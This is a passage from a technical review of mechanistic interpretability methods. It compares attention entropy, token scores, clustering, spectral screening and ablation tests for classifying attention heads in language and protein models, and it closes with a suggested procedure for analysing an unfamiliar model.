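On the first dataset, ablating head 2 had an effect roughly five times as large as the largest effect of any head numbered 0 or 1 in any layer. Depth cannot explain the difference, because both heads are in the same layer and process the same input, and their entropies are too close to explain it. Gupta and colleagues conclude that selective attention is not sufficient for a head to be causally necessary, which a single clear counterexample is enough to show.

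Elsewhere they are more favourable to entropy. Head 2 had its lowest entropy, 0.21, in layer 6, the same layer where restoring its clean activation to a corrupted run helped most on the first dataset. They present these two results as convergent evidence that the layer does something important. But head 2's entropy in layer 6 was also 0.21 on the second dataset, and its largest patching effect on that dataset was in layer 13, where its entropy was 0.31. That effect was negative, so the clean activation pushed the prediction further from the correct one. Ablation pointed to different layers again, layer 0 on the first dataset and layer 16 on the second.

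Heads with the same number in different layers have separate weights, so "head 2" in layer 0 and "head 2" in layer 6 need not have anything in common. The model therefore has 54 distinct heads, and correlating entropy with ablation effect across all of them would be more informative than matching up a few peaks. But the study reports entropy for only five layers.

It is hard to say how far this applies to language models, because TabPFN's heads distribute their attention over at most 35 blocks of columns and the ablation effects are small even for the most important head. The study also compares levels of entropy on one kind of input, so it doesn't contradict Fields's finding about changes between prompts. A comparable experiment on GPT-2 small would ablate heads in the same layer with matching shifts.

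### The circuit changes with the prompt

All these comparisons treat "circuit head" as a fixed label, which the original study gave reasons to doubt. When Wang and colleagues ablated every head outside the circuit, the remaining heads preserved 87 per cent of the logit difference. They then removed the same set of heads from both the circuit and the full model and compared the resulting logit differences. These stayed close for random sets and for whole classes of heads, but when they searched for the worst case, they found sets for which the logit differences were up to 3.09 apart, which is 87 per cent of the original value. Heads outside the circuit must therefore be able to produce much of the logit difference in some conditions, and a few of Fields's apparent false alarms could be among them.

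The circuit also depends on the wording. It detects the repeated name and suppresses it, so it should work less well if both names repeat. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting a sentence that mentions Mary again, such as "Mary had a good day", before the part in which John gives her something. The model preferred the wrong name in 23 per cent of these cases, but in only 0.4 per cent when the extra sentence mentioned John instead, so adding a sentence did not by itself cause the errors. The S-inhibition heads attended to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John", a pattern that the original analysis doesn't cover.

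The model still got about three-quarters of these sentences right, which the simple account of the circuit doesn't predict. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) extends the idea to prompts that mention Mary three times and John twice. If the circuit suppresses the most repeated name, the model should now answer "John".

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traces a separate circuit for each prompt. The method starts from a head that attends from one token to another and looks for the earlier components that caused this. It splits the residual stream into the outputs of those components, and splits each output further along the directions that the head's QK circuit is sensitive to. It then removes the most influential pieces one by one until the attention weight falls below a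 threshold. The removed pieces are the signals that the head was responding to. Repeating the procedure on the heads that wrote these signals traces the circuit further back. This takes one run of the model and no patching.

In GPT-2 small, the traces fell into distinct groups according to the order of the names, with "Mary and John … John" in one group and "John and Mary … John" in the other. Heads received systematically different signals in the two groups, which Franco and colleagues interpret as different ways of identifying the right name. In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, small changes in wording mattered instead. When Franco and colleagues gave the models the task in several languages, the same components tended to reappear but the signals were often specific to the language, so the same heads can attend for different reasons.

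Fields says his 50 prompts have exactly the same format as his example, in which the repeated name comes second in the opening clause. If so, his test covers only one of the two groups.

The split by name order does not occur in every model. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) clustered prompts for the same task in two larger models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and a Llama model. In these models, both name orders shared a cluster. Sentences with three people formed their own cluster, and passive sentences mostly did too.

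However, circuits that look different do not always compute different things. Bayat Makou and colleagues, whose 75 copying circuits differed in structure, found that connections unique to the circuits for rare or common tokens also improved performance on the other kinds of token. Repeated searches on the same kind of input also produced different circuits. This doesn't refute the groups that Franco and colleagues found, because they studied a different task and different models. Differing signals are also better evidence of different mechanisms than differing lists of components. But the most direct check is to test a circuit found with one name order on the other.

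The safest labels for testing attention measures would come from ablating every head on the same prompts that supply the attention rows. Fields's 100 prompts and GPT-2 small's 144 heads would require 14,400 short runs, which is little computation for such a small model. Each head would then have a measured effect on those prompts instead of a yes-or-no label from a study that used other sentences. Heads with backups would still need to be ablated together, since removing name movers one at a time understates the group's effect.

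## Combining concentration, attended tokens and causal tests

A head that puts most of its attention on one particular token, such as the induction target, must have concentrated attention. But a head with concentrated attention may be attending to some other token, so entropy is most informative for heads with low token scores. Several studies have combined both kinds of measure with ablation to classify all the heads in a model.

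### What a token score implies about entropy

Suppose that a query can attend to n keys and that one of them gets weight s. The identity that separated a sink from the rest of its row holds for any key, so the entropy is h(s) + (1 − s) H_rest, where h(s) is the entropy of the two-way choice between this key and all the others. H_rest covers n − 1 keys and can't exceed log(n − 1), so

H ≤ h(s) + (1 − s) log(n − 1).

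With 512 visible keys, the maximum entropy is 6.24 nats. A weight of 0.90 on one key limits the entropy to 0.95 nats, equivalent to an even spread over fewer than three tokens. A weight of 0.30 limits it only to 4.98 nats, or about 145 tokens. The bound is concave in the score s, so it also applies to a head's average score and average entropy over many queries with the same number of keys. If the score adds up the weights on k of the n visible keys, the bound becomes h(s) + s log k + (1 − s) log(n − k).

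Entropy implies less about the scores. The entropy H is the average of log(1/a_j), weighted by the attention weights a_j. The smallest of these terms is log(1/a_max), where a_max is the largest weight, so a_max is at least e^(−H). An entropy of 0.5 nats therefore guarantees that some key has at least about 0.61 of the attention, but it could be any key. With 512 keys and this entropy, the head's induction score could be anything from almost 0 to about 0.95.

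Measuring entropy adds little for a head with an induction score of 0.9, but for a head with a score of 0.1, it shows whether the attention is spread over the whole text or focused on tokens other than the induction target.

### Splitting entropy by token group

A standard rule for entropy makes it possible to see both kinds of information at once. Put every visible key in exactly one group. Let m_g be the total weight on group g, and let H_g be the entropy within the group after rescaling its weights to sum to 1. Then

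H = −Σ m_g log m_g + Σ m_g H_g.

The first sum is the entropy between groups. The second is the entropy within them, weighted by how much attention each group gets.

In the running example, BOS A B C D A, suppose that a head at the second A puts 0.6 on BOS, 0.3 on the induction target B, and 0.025 on each of the other four keys. With BOS, B and the other four keys as the groups, the weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1:

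- The entropy between groups is 0.898 nats.
- The entropy within groups is 0.1 × log 4, or 0.139 nats. BOS and B contribute nothing because each is alone in its group.
- The total is 1.037 nats.

Total entropy alone would make this head look only moderately selective. The split shows that most of that entropy comes from dividing attention between a sink and the induction target. The head's induction score is 0.30, which is the share of its attention that goes to B. If we remove BOS and rescale, the score is 0.75, which measures how strongly the head prefers B among the remaining tokens. Reporting the BOS weight with either score lets a reader calculate the other.

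Another head could have the same six weights in a different order, with 0.6 on C, 0.3 on D and 0.025 on each of the other four keys. Its total entropy is also 1.037 nats, but less than a quarter of that is between the groups. Its attention is concentrated on a few keys, but the groups don't describe which ones.

The KL divergence from uniform attention splits in the same way, and its two parts are easier to interpret:

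log n − H = Σ m_g log(m_g / u_g) + Σ m_g (log n_g − H_g),

where n_g is the number of keys in the group and u_g = n_g / n is the weight the group would get from a uniform head. Both heads have a divergence of 0.755 nats. The groups account for all of it in the first head and for 32 per cent in the second. A head with a large divergence and a low percentage is worth inspecting by eye, because it attends selectively to something that the chosen scores miss. The head that matches rhymes in Claude 3.5 Haiku should look like this if the groups cover only exact token matches.

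The groups must not overlap, so a token that is both the previous token and the induction target must go into one of those two groups or a group of its own. The products m_g H_g must be computed for each row before averaging over queries, because multiplying the average weight by the average entropy gives a different result.

### Thresholds for three scores, with entropy as a tie-breaker

Bayat Makou and colleagues combined token scores with entropy to label all 1,088 heads in their five Pythia models. They used 22-token prompts that end partway through a repeated sequence, such as A B C D … A B C, and averaged each head's attention from the last token. Their rule has four steps:

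1. Measure the attention to the previous token, to BOS and to the earlier occurrence of the current token. Divide these by their thresholds, which are 0.20, 0.30 and 0.15.
2. If the largest result is above 1 and at least 1.5 times the next largest, give the head that role.
3. Otherwise, label the head diffuse if its entropy is at least 3.0 bits, equivalent to an even spread over eight tokens.
4. If its entropy is lower, give it the role with the highest score, provided that the score passes its threshold. If no score does, label it diffuse anyway.

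Entropy is used to classify only the heads that can't be classified by their token scores. A head with 0.35 of its attention on BOS and the rest spread evenly over the other 21 tokens counts as a sink head, although its entropy is 3.8 bits.

The last step causes a bigger problem because the rule assigns the "induction" role based on attention to the earlier copy of the current token, which is the duplicate-token pattern. A textbook induction head that puts 0.9 of its attention on the token after that copy would fail all three thresholds and be called diffuse, although its attention is very concentrated. Bayat Makou and colleagues state this definition openly and measure attention to the following token separately. They found 100 heads that put at least 0.15 of their attention on that token.

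When they used that token in the rule instead, 86.9 per cent of the labels stayed the same. Agreement within the rare categories is more informative than this overall figure, because most heads are sink heads or diffuse under either definition. In Pythia-1.4B, for example, 67 per cent of heads were sink heads, 27 per cent were diffuse, 4 per cent were previous-token heads and 2 per cent were induction heads. The published percentages imply that only about 27 heads across all five models had the induction label under the original definition, so at least 73 of the 100 heads with the usual induction pattern must have had a different label.

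Individual labels also depend on the thresholds. Halving or doubling the thresholds changed between 7 and 35 per cent of the labels. Comparisons between groups of heads were less sensitive to the thresholds. Sink heads were significantly under-represented among the connections shared by the circuits in all 25 combinations of model and threshold setting. Previous-token heads were over-represented in all 25, significantly so in 20. The labels are good enough to compare groups of heads, but a claim about a single head needs to be based on its scores.

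### Clustering heads in protein models

*Induction Meets Biology* groups attention heads with a clustering algorithm instead of fixed thresholds. It studies two models, ESM-3 and ESM-C, that predict a hidden amino acid in a protein. Each protein contains a segment that occurs twice, sometimes with small changes, so a model can often find the answer in the other copy. Before clustering, the paper applies attribution patching, an approximate causal test that uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching each component. The clustering includes only the heads that this test consistently selected, which are 149 of 1,152 in ESM-3 and 102 of 648 in ESM-C.

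For each head, the paper computes normalised entropy, attention to the start and end tokens, and preference for particular amino acids. Three other features are less common:

- Relative position: for each query, find the key with the largest weight and its distance from the query as a fraction of the protein's length. The score is 1 minus the standard deviation of these distances, so a head with a constant offset scores 1.
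- Repeat focus: the logarithm of the average largest weight for queries inside the repeated segments, divided by the same average for queries outside them.
- Context sensitivity: the KL divergence between the head's attention rows on the original protein and on an altered one, in which similar amino acids replace those in the other copy of the segment.

The features also include an induction score and two measures of the head's output, its length relative to the whole layer's output and how strongly it favours a few amino acids. The k-means algorithm, which groups points around a chosen number of centres, then produced three clusters. Their averages in ESM-C were:

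| Feature | Position heads (62) | Induction heads (12) | Amino-acid heads (28) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised entropy | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Induction score | 0.03 | 0.49 | 0.04 |
| Relative position | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Context sensitivity | 0.09 | 0.76 | 0.29 |
| Repeat focus | 0.05 | 0.86 | 0.08 |

The induction heads have intermediate entropy, and the order is the same in ESM-3 (0.32, 0.54 and 0.77). A search for the most concentrated heads would therefore have found mostly position heads. The average also doesn't show that the induction heads' attention is much sharper when there is something to match. Their repeat focus of 0.86 means that their largest weight is typically about 2.4 times as large inside the repeated segments as outside them.

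The induction heads' relative-position score of 0.70 doesn't show that they attend at a roughly fixed distance, because a head with no fixed distance can score just as high. For example, if a head always attends to the start token, its distance varies evenly from 0 to the length of the protein. The standard deviation of these distances is 0.29 times the protein's length, so the head would score 0.71.

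The induction score also loses information because it averages a matching score and a copying score. A head that attends perfectly to the matching token but copies nothing gets 0.5, the same as a head that does both moderately well. Keeping the two scores separate would distinguish these cases.

Statistical tests found that every feature differs between the clusters, but some difference was guaranteed because the algorithm used those same features to form them. For ESM-C, one standard criterion slightly favoured two clusters, but the researchers chose three, partly because two would have merged the position heads with the amino-acid heads. Attribution to the model's output better supports the grouping. In ESM-3, the average direct effect of the induction heads was about 5 times that of the amino-acid heads and 16 times that of the position heads. This evidence is not fully independent either,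 because two of the clustering features already describe the heads' outputs.

A head in one cluster can also have more than one role. Thirteen of the 43 amino-acid heads in ESM-3 had unusually high repeat focus, so they respond to repetition as well.

### Screening by output, then by attention, then by ablation

Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, describes a three-step recipe that begins with the outputs of heads instead of their attention. The first step measures how varied a head's output is across a batch of texts:

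1. Take the head's output at the query position in each text and stack these vectors into a matrix.
2. Compute the matrix's singular values σ_i, which measure how much of the output lies along each of a set of perpendicular directions.
3. Turn them into shares, p_i = σ_i² / Σ σ_j², and exponentiate the entropy of the shares.

The result is an effective number of directions in the head's output, similar to the effective number of tokens. Xu calls it the participation ratio. It is close to 1 if the head's output points in nearly the same direction on every text, and high if the output varies in many directions. This should separate a sink head from an equally concentrated induction head, because the sink head keeps passing on the same information, while the induction head's output depends on the token it copies. Xu adds up the ratio's excess over 1 during training, so that heads whose ratio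 stays high rank first.

The second step is a content measure called selectivity, the attention to a target token divided by a baseline for the other tokens. The printed formula sets this baseline to the weight each other token would get if the head attended uniformly, so selectivity could not exceed 255 on a 256-token text. But the paper reports values up to about 100 million, so Xu presumably divided by the head's actual average attention to the other tokens. If so, the cut-off of 50 for induction heads corresponds to a weight of only about 0.16 on the target token.

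The third step sets the outputs of all the selected heads to zero together. It compares the damage with that from removing an equal number of random heads in the same layers. The test texts consist of random tokens in which one token, A, occurs twice, and the model has to predict the token that followed the first A. These are the percentages of correct predictions:

| Model | Heads removed | Before | After | After removing random heads |
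|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-style model, 124M | 6 with highest spectral rank | 16.1 | 0.85 | 10.6 |
| Pythia-1B | 3 by selectivity | 4.05 | 0.25 | 4.40 |
| OLMo-1B | 3 by selectivity | 1.00 | 0.05 | 2.20 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 4 by selectivity | 4.80 | 0.00 | 1.30 |

The selected heads matter more than the random ones in every model, but the starting accuracy is very low, perhaps partly because the test contains only a single isolated repeat. Removing the selected heads from OLMo-1B reduced its correct answers on 2,000 texts from 20 to 1. The random controls also gave strange results. In Pythia-1B, removing one random set of 11 heads raised accuracy from 4 to 36 per cent, and removing eight other sets raised it to 8 per cent on average. Xu found no consistent explanation. The result on ordinary web text is more convincing. Removing the four OLMoE heads lowered accuracy on tokens that had occurred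 earlier by 7.5 times as much as removing random heads did.

The first step, ranking heads by spectral rank, was a poor filter in larger models. In Pythia-410M, removing the six heads with the highest spectral rank lowered accuracy only from 3.7 to 2.1 per cent. Removing all 11 heads with an induction selectivity of at least 50 lowered it to zero, and only three of those 11 were among the top 30 by spectral rank. Many heads have varied outputs for reasons unrelated to induction. Xu therefore treats high spectral rank as a general sign of specialisation and recommends screening every head by selectivity in models dominated by attention sinks.

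One of those 11 heads, head 14 in layer 11, attends much like the hypothetical head with 0.6 on BOS and 0.3 on B. Its selectivity is 287 for the first token and 124 for the induction target, which correspond to weights of roughly 0.53 and 0.33 if the baseline is the average over all other tokens. Classifying each head by its highest score would make this a sink head, but removing it alone halved the model's accuracy on the induction test. A screen should therefore keep all of a head's scores.

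A head with a low score can still be important. When Xu removed eight previous-token heads from Pythia-1B, induction accuracy fell to zero, although none of the eight was among the heads selected for induction. Screening for heads that perform the final step of a circuit will therefore miss the heads that perform the earlier steps.

### High scores with small effects

*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) ranked heads by their attention to the induction target on repeated random tokens and removed the top five in each model. In four models, removing these heads alone had a meaningful effect. In GPT-2-medium and GPT-2-large, the effect was only 4.7 and 3.6 per cent, which the paper attributes to other heads compensating for the removed ones.

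Removing more heads at once leaves fewer that could take over, but it can damage the model more generally. The paper removed a group of 184 heads, a quarter of all the heads in GPT-2-large. The effect rose to 108.5 per cent, but control groups also had effects of 20.3 and 23.9 per cent. The loss on ordinary text rose by 4.8 nats, so the typical probability of the correct token fell by a factor of about 120. After that much damage, a failure to continue repeated text is only weak evidence about induction in particular.

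A smaller group gave a clearer result in a 51-million-parameter model that Xu trained to recall a code word from earlier in the text. The spectral measure had picked out four heads in the first layer:

| Heads removed | Attention to the code word | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 84.3% |
| Head 3 | 0.15 | 83.1% |
| Head 6 | 0.14 | 80.7% |
| Head 14 | 0.23 | 77.2% |
| Head 15 | 0.27 | 59.6% |
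| All four | – | 15.1% |
| Four other heads in the layer | 0.03 to 0.05 | 84.7% |

The separate losses add up to 37 percentage points, but removing all four heads together caused a loss of 69. Someone who tested only head 3 would have concluded that its attention to the code word hardly matters.

The choice of control heads affects such comparisons. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* removes heads in order of induction score and draws its random control heads from outside the top 300. This keeps strong induction heads out of the control, but the control heads may come from other layers, and some layers matter more than others whatever their heads attend to. Xu's control has the same number of heads in each layer but can include weaker induction heads, which may be why random removal did so much damage in OLMoE. Using both controls would help separate the effect of layer from the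 effect of removing weaker induction heads.

### Replacing the attention pattern with its description

A more direct test of a head's label than ablation is to keep the head and replace its attention with the pattern that the label describes. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research did this in a replication published with the paper by Olsson and colleagues, using two-layer models without MLPs. He compared the resulting loss with the loss after ablating the head:

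- For a previous-token head, attending to exactly the previous token recovered 99 per cent of the difference.
- For an induction head, attending to the first token and to exact single-token matches recovered about 65 per cent.
- Including matches of two tokens recovered another 10 per cent.

The label "previous-token head" therefore described almost all of the first head's attention that mattered for the loss. About a quarter of the induction head's benefit came from attention that neither kind of match describes. A prefix-matching score can't show this because it measures only the weight on the expected token, not how useful the remaining weight is.

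Ablation can also test whether a head's selective attention matters. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* includes an ablation that replaces a head's attention scores with their mean. If the mean is taken over each row, the attention becomes uniform, so the head still moves information but no longer selects which tokens it comes from. If the head passes on much the same information either way, this change would have little effect on the model's performance, though removing the head's output could still make it worse.

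### A procedure for an unfamiliar model

The published methods suggest an order of work in which cheap measurements narrow the search and causal tests settle what they can:

1. **Screen every head with both families.** Run the model on repeated random tokens and on ordinary text. For each head, record the weight on every known sink, the token scores, the entropy of the remaining attention, and how much of the KL divergence the token groups explain. Plotting two of these measures against each other, as Luger and colleagues do in HeadVis, makes unusual heads easy to find. Cut-offs should be low at this stage. In Xu's models, a selectivity of 2 left 21 to 38 per cent of heads for closer study and kept every head that scored 10 or more.
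2. **Compare prompts that trigger the behaviour with prompts that don't.** Use texts of equal length and measure at the position where the head should act. Besides the change in entropy that Fields tested, compute the KL divergence between the two attention rows. If a head moves 0.90 of its attention from BOS to B in the running example, its entropy doesn't change, but the divergence between the rows is 3.35 nats.
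3. **Check what the head writes.** Measure the length of its output and its direct effect on the logits of the relevant tokens. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) also simulates what a head would write if it attended perfectly to a chosen token. With this method, a researcher can test whether a head turns "1" into "2" without waiting for a text on which it attends to "1".
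4. **Intervene.** Ablate the candidates one at a time and then together, and compare them with several random sets from the same layers. Patch activations between the two kinds of prompt to test the specific behaviour. If a head matters, replace its attention with the pattern that its label describes.

The second step needs prompts on which the head has nothing to do. In small models trained on an induction task, *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions* (2026) measures the attention weight on BOS only at positions where no informed prediction is possible. It counts a head as a sink head if this weight averages more than 0.9. An induction head can meet this definition and still attend to the right token when one is available.

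The measures will often disagree, and the kind of disagreement suggests what to check next:

| Result | Possible explanation | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Low entropy, but low scores for all the chosen tokens | Another token serves as a sink, or the head matches by meaning or sound | List the attended tokens, then use QK attributions |
| High entropy on average, but a high score on some queries | The head is active only on certain inputs | Separate the queries that trigger it from the rest |
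| Same entropy on both kinds of prompt, but a large divergence between rows | The head switches from a sink to a target | Compare the weight on each token group |
| High score, but a short output | The attended token has a small value vector | Measure contribution weights |
| High score and a long output, but little effect when removed | Other heads compensate, or no later component uses the output | Ablate the likely backups together |
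| Low score, but a large effect when removed | The head supplies information to a later head, or does a different job | Patch its connections to later heads |
| Random heads in the same layers have a similar effect | The layer matters generally, or zeroing heads damages the model | Use mean ablation and more random sets |
| High score, but the attended token becomes less likely | Copy suppression | Measure the direct logit effect with and without the earlier prediction |
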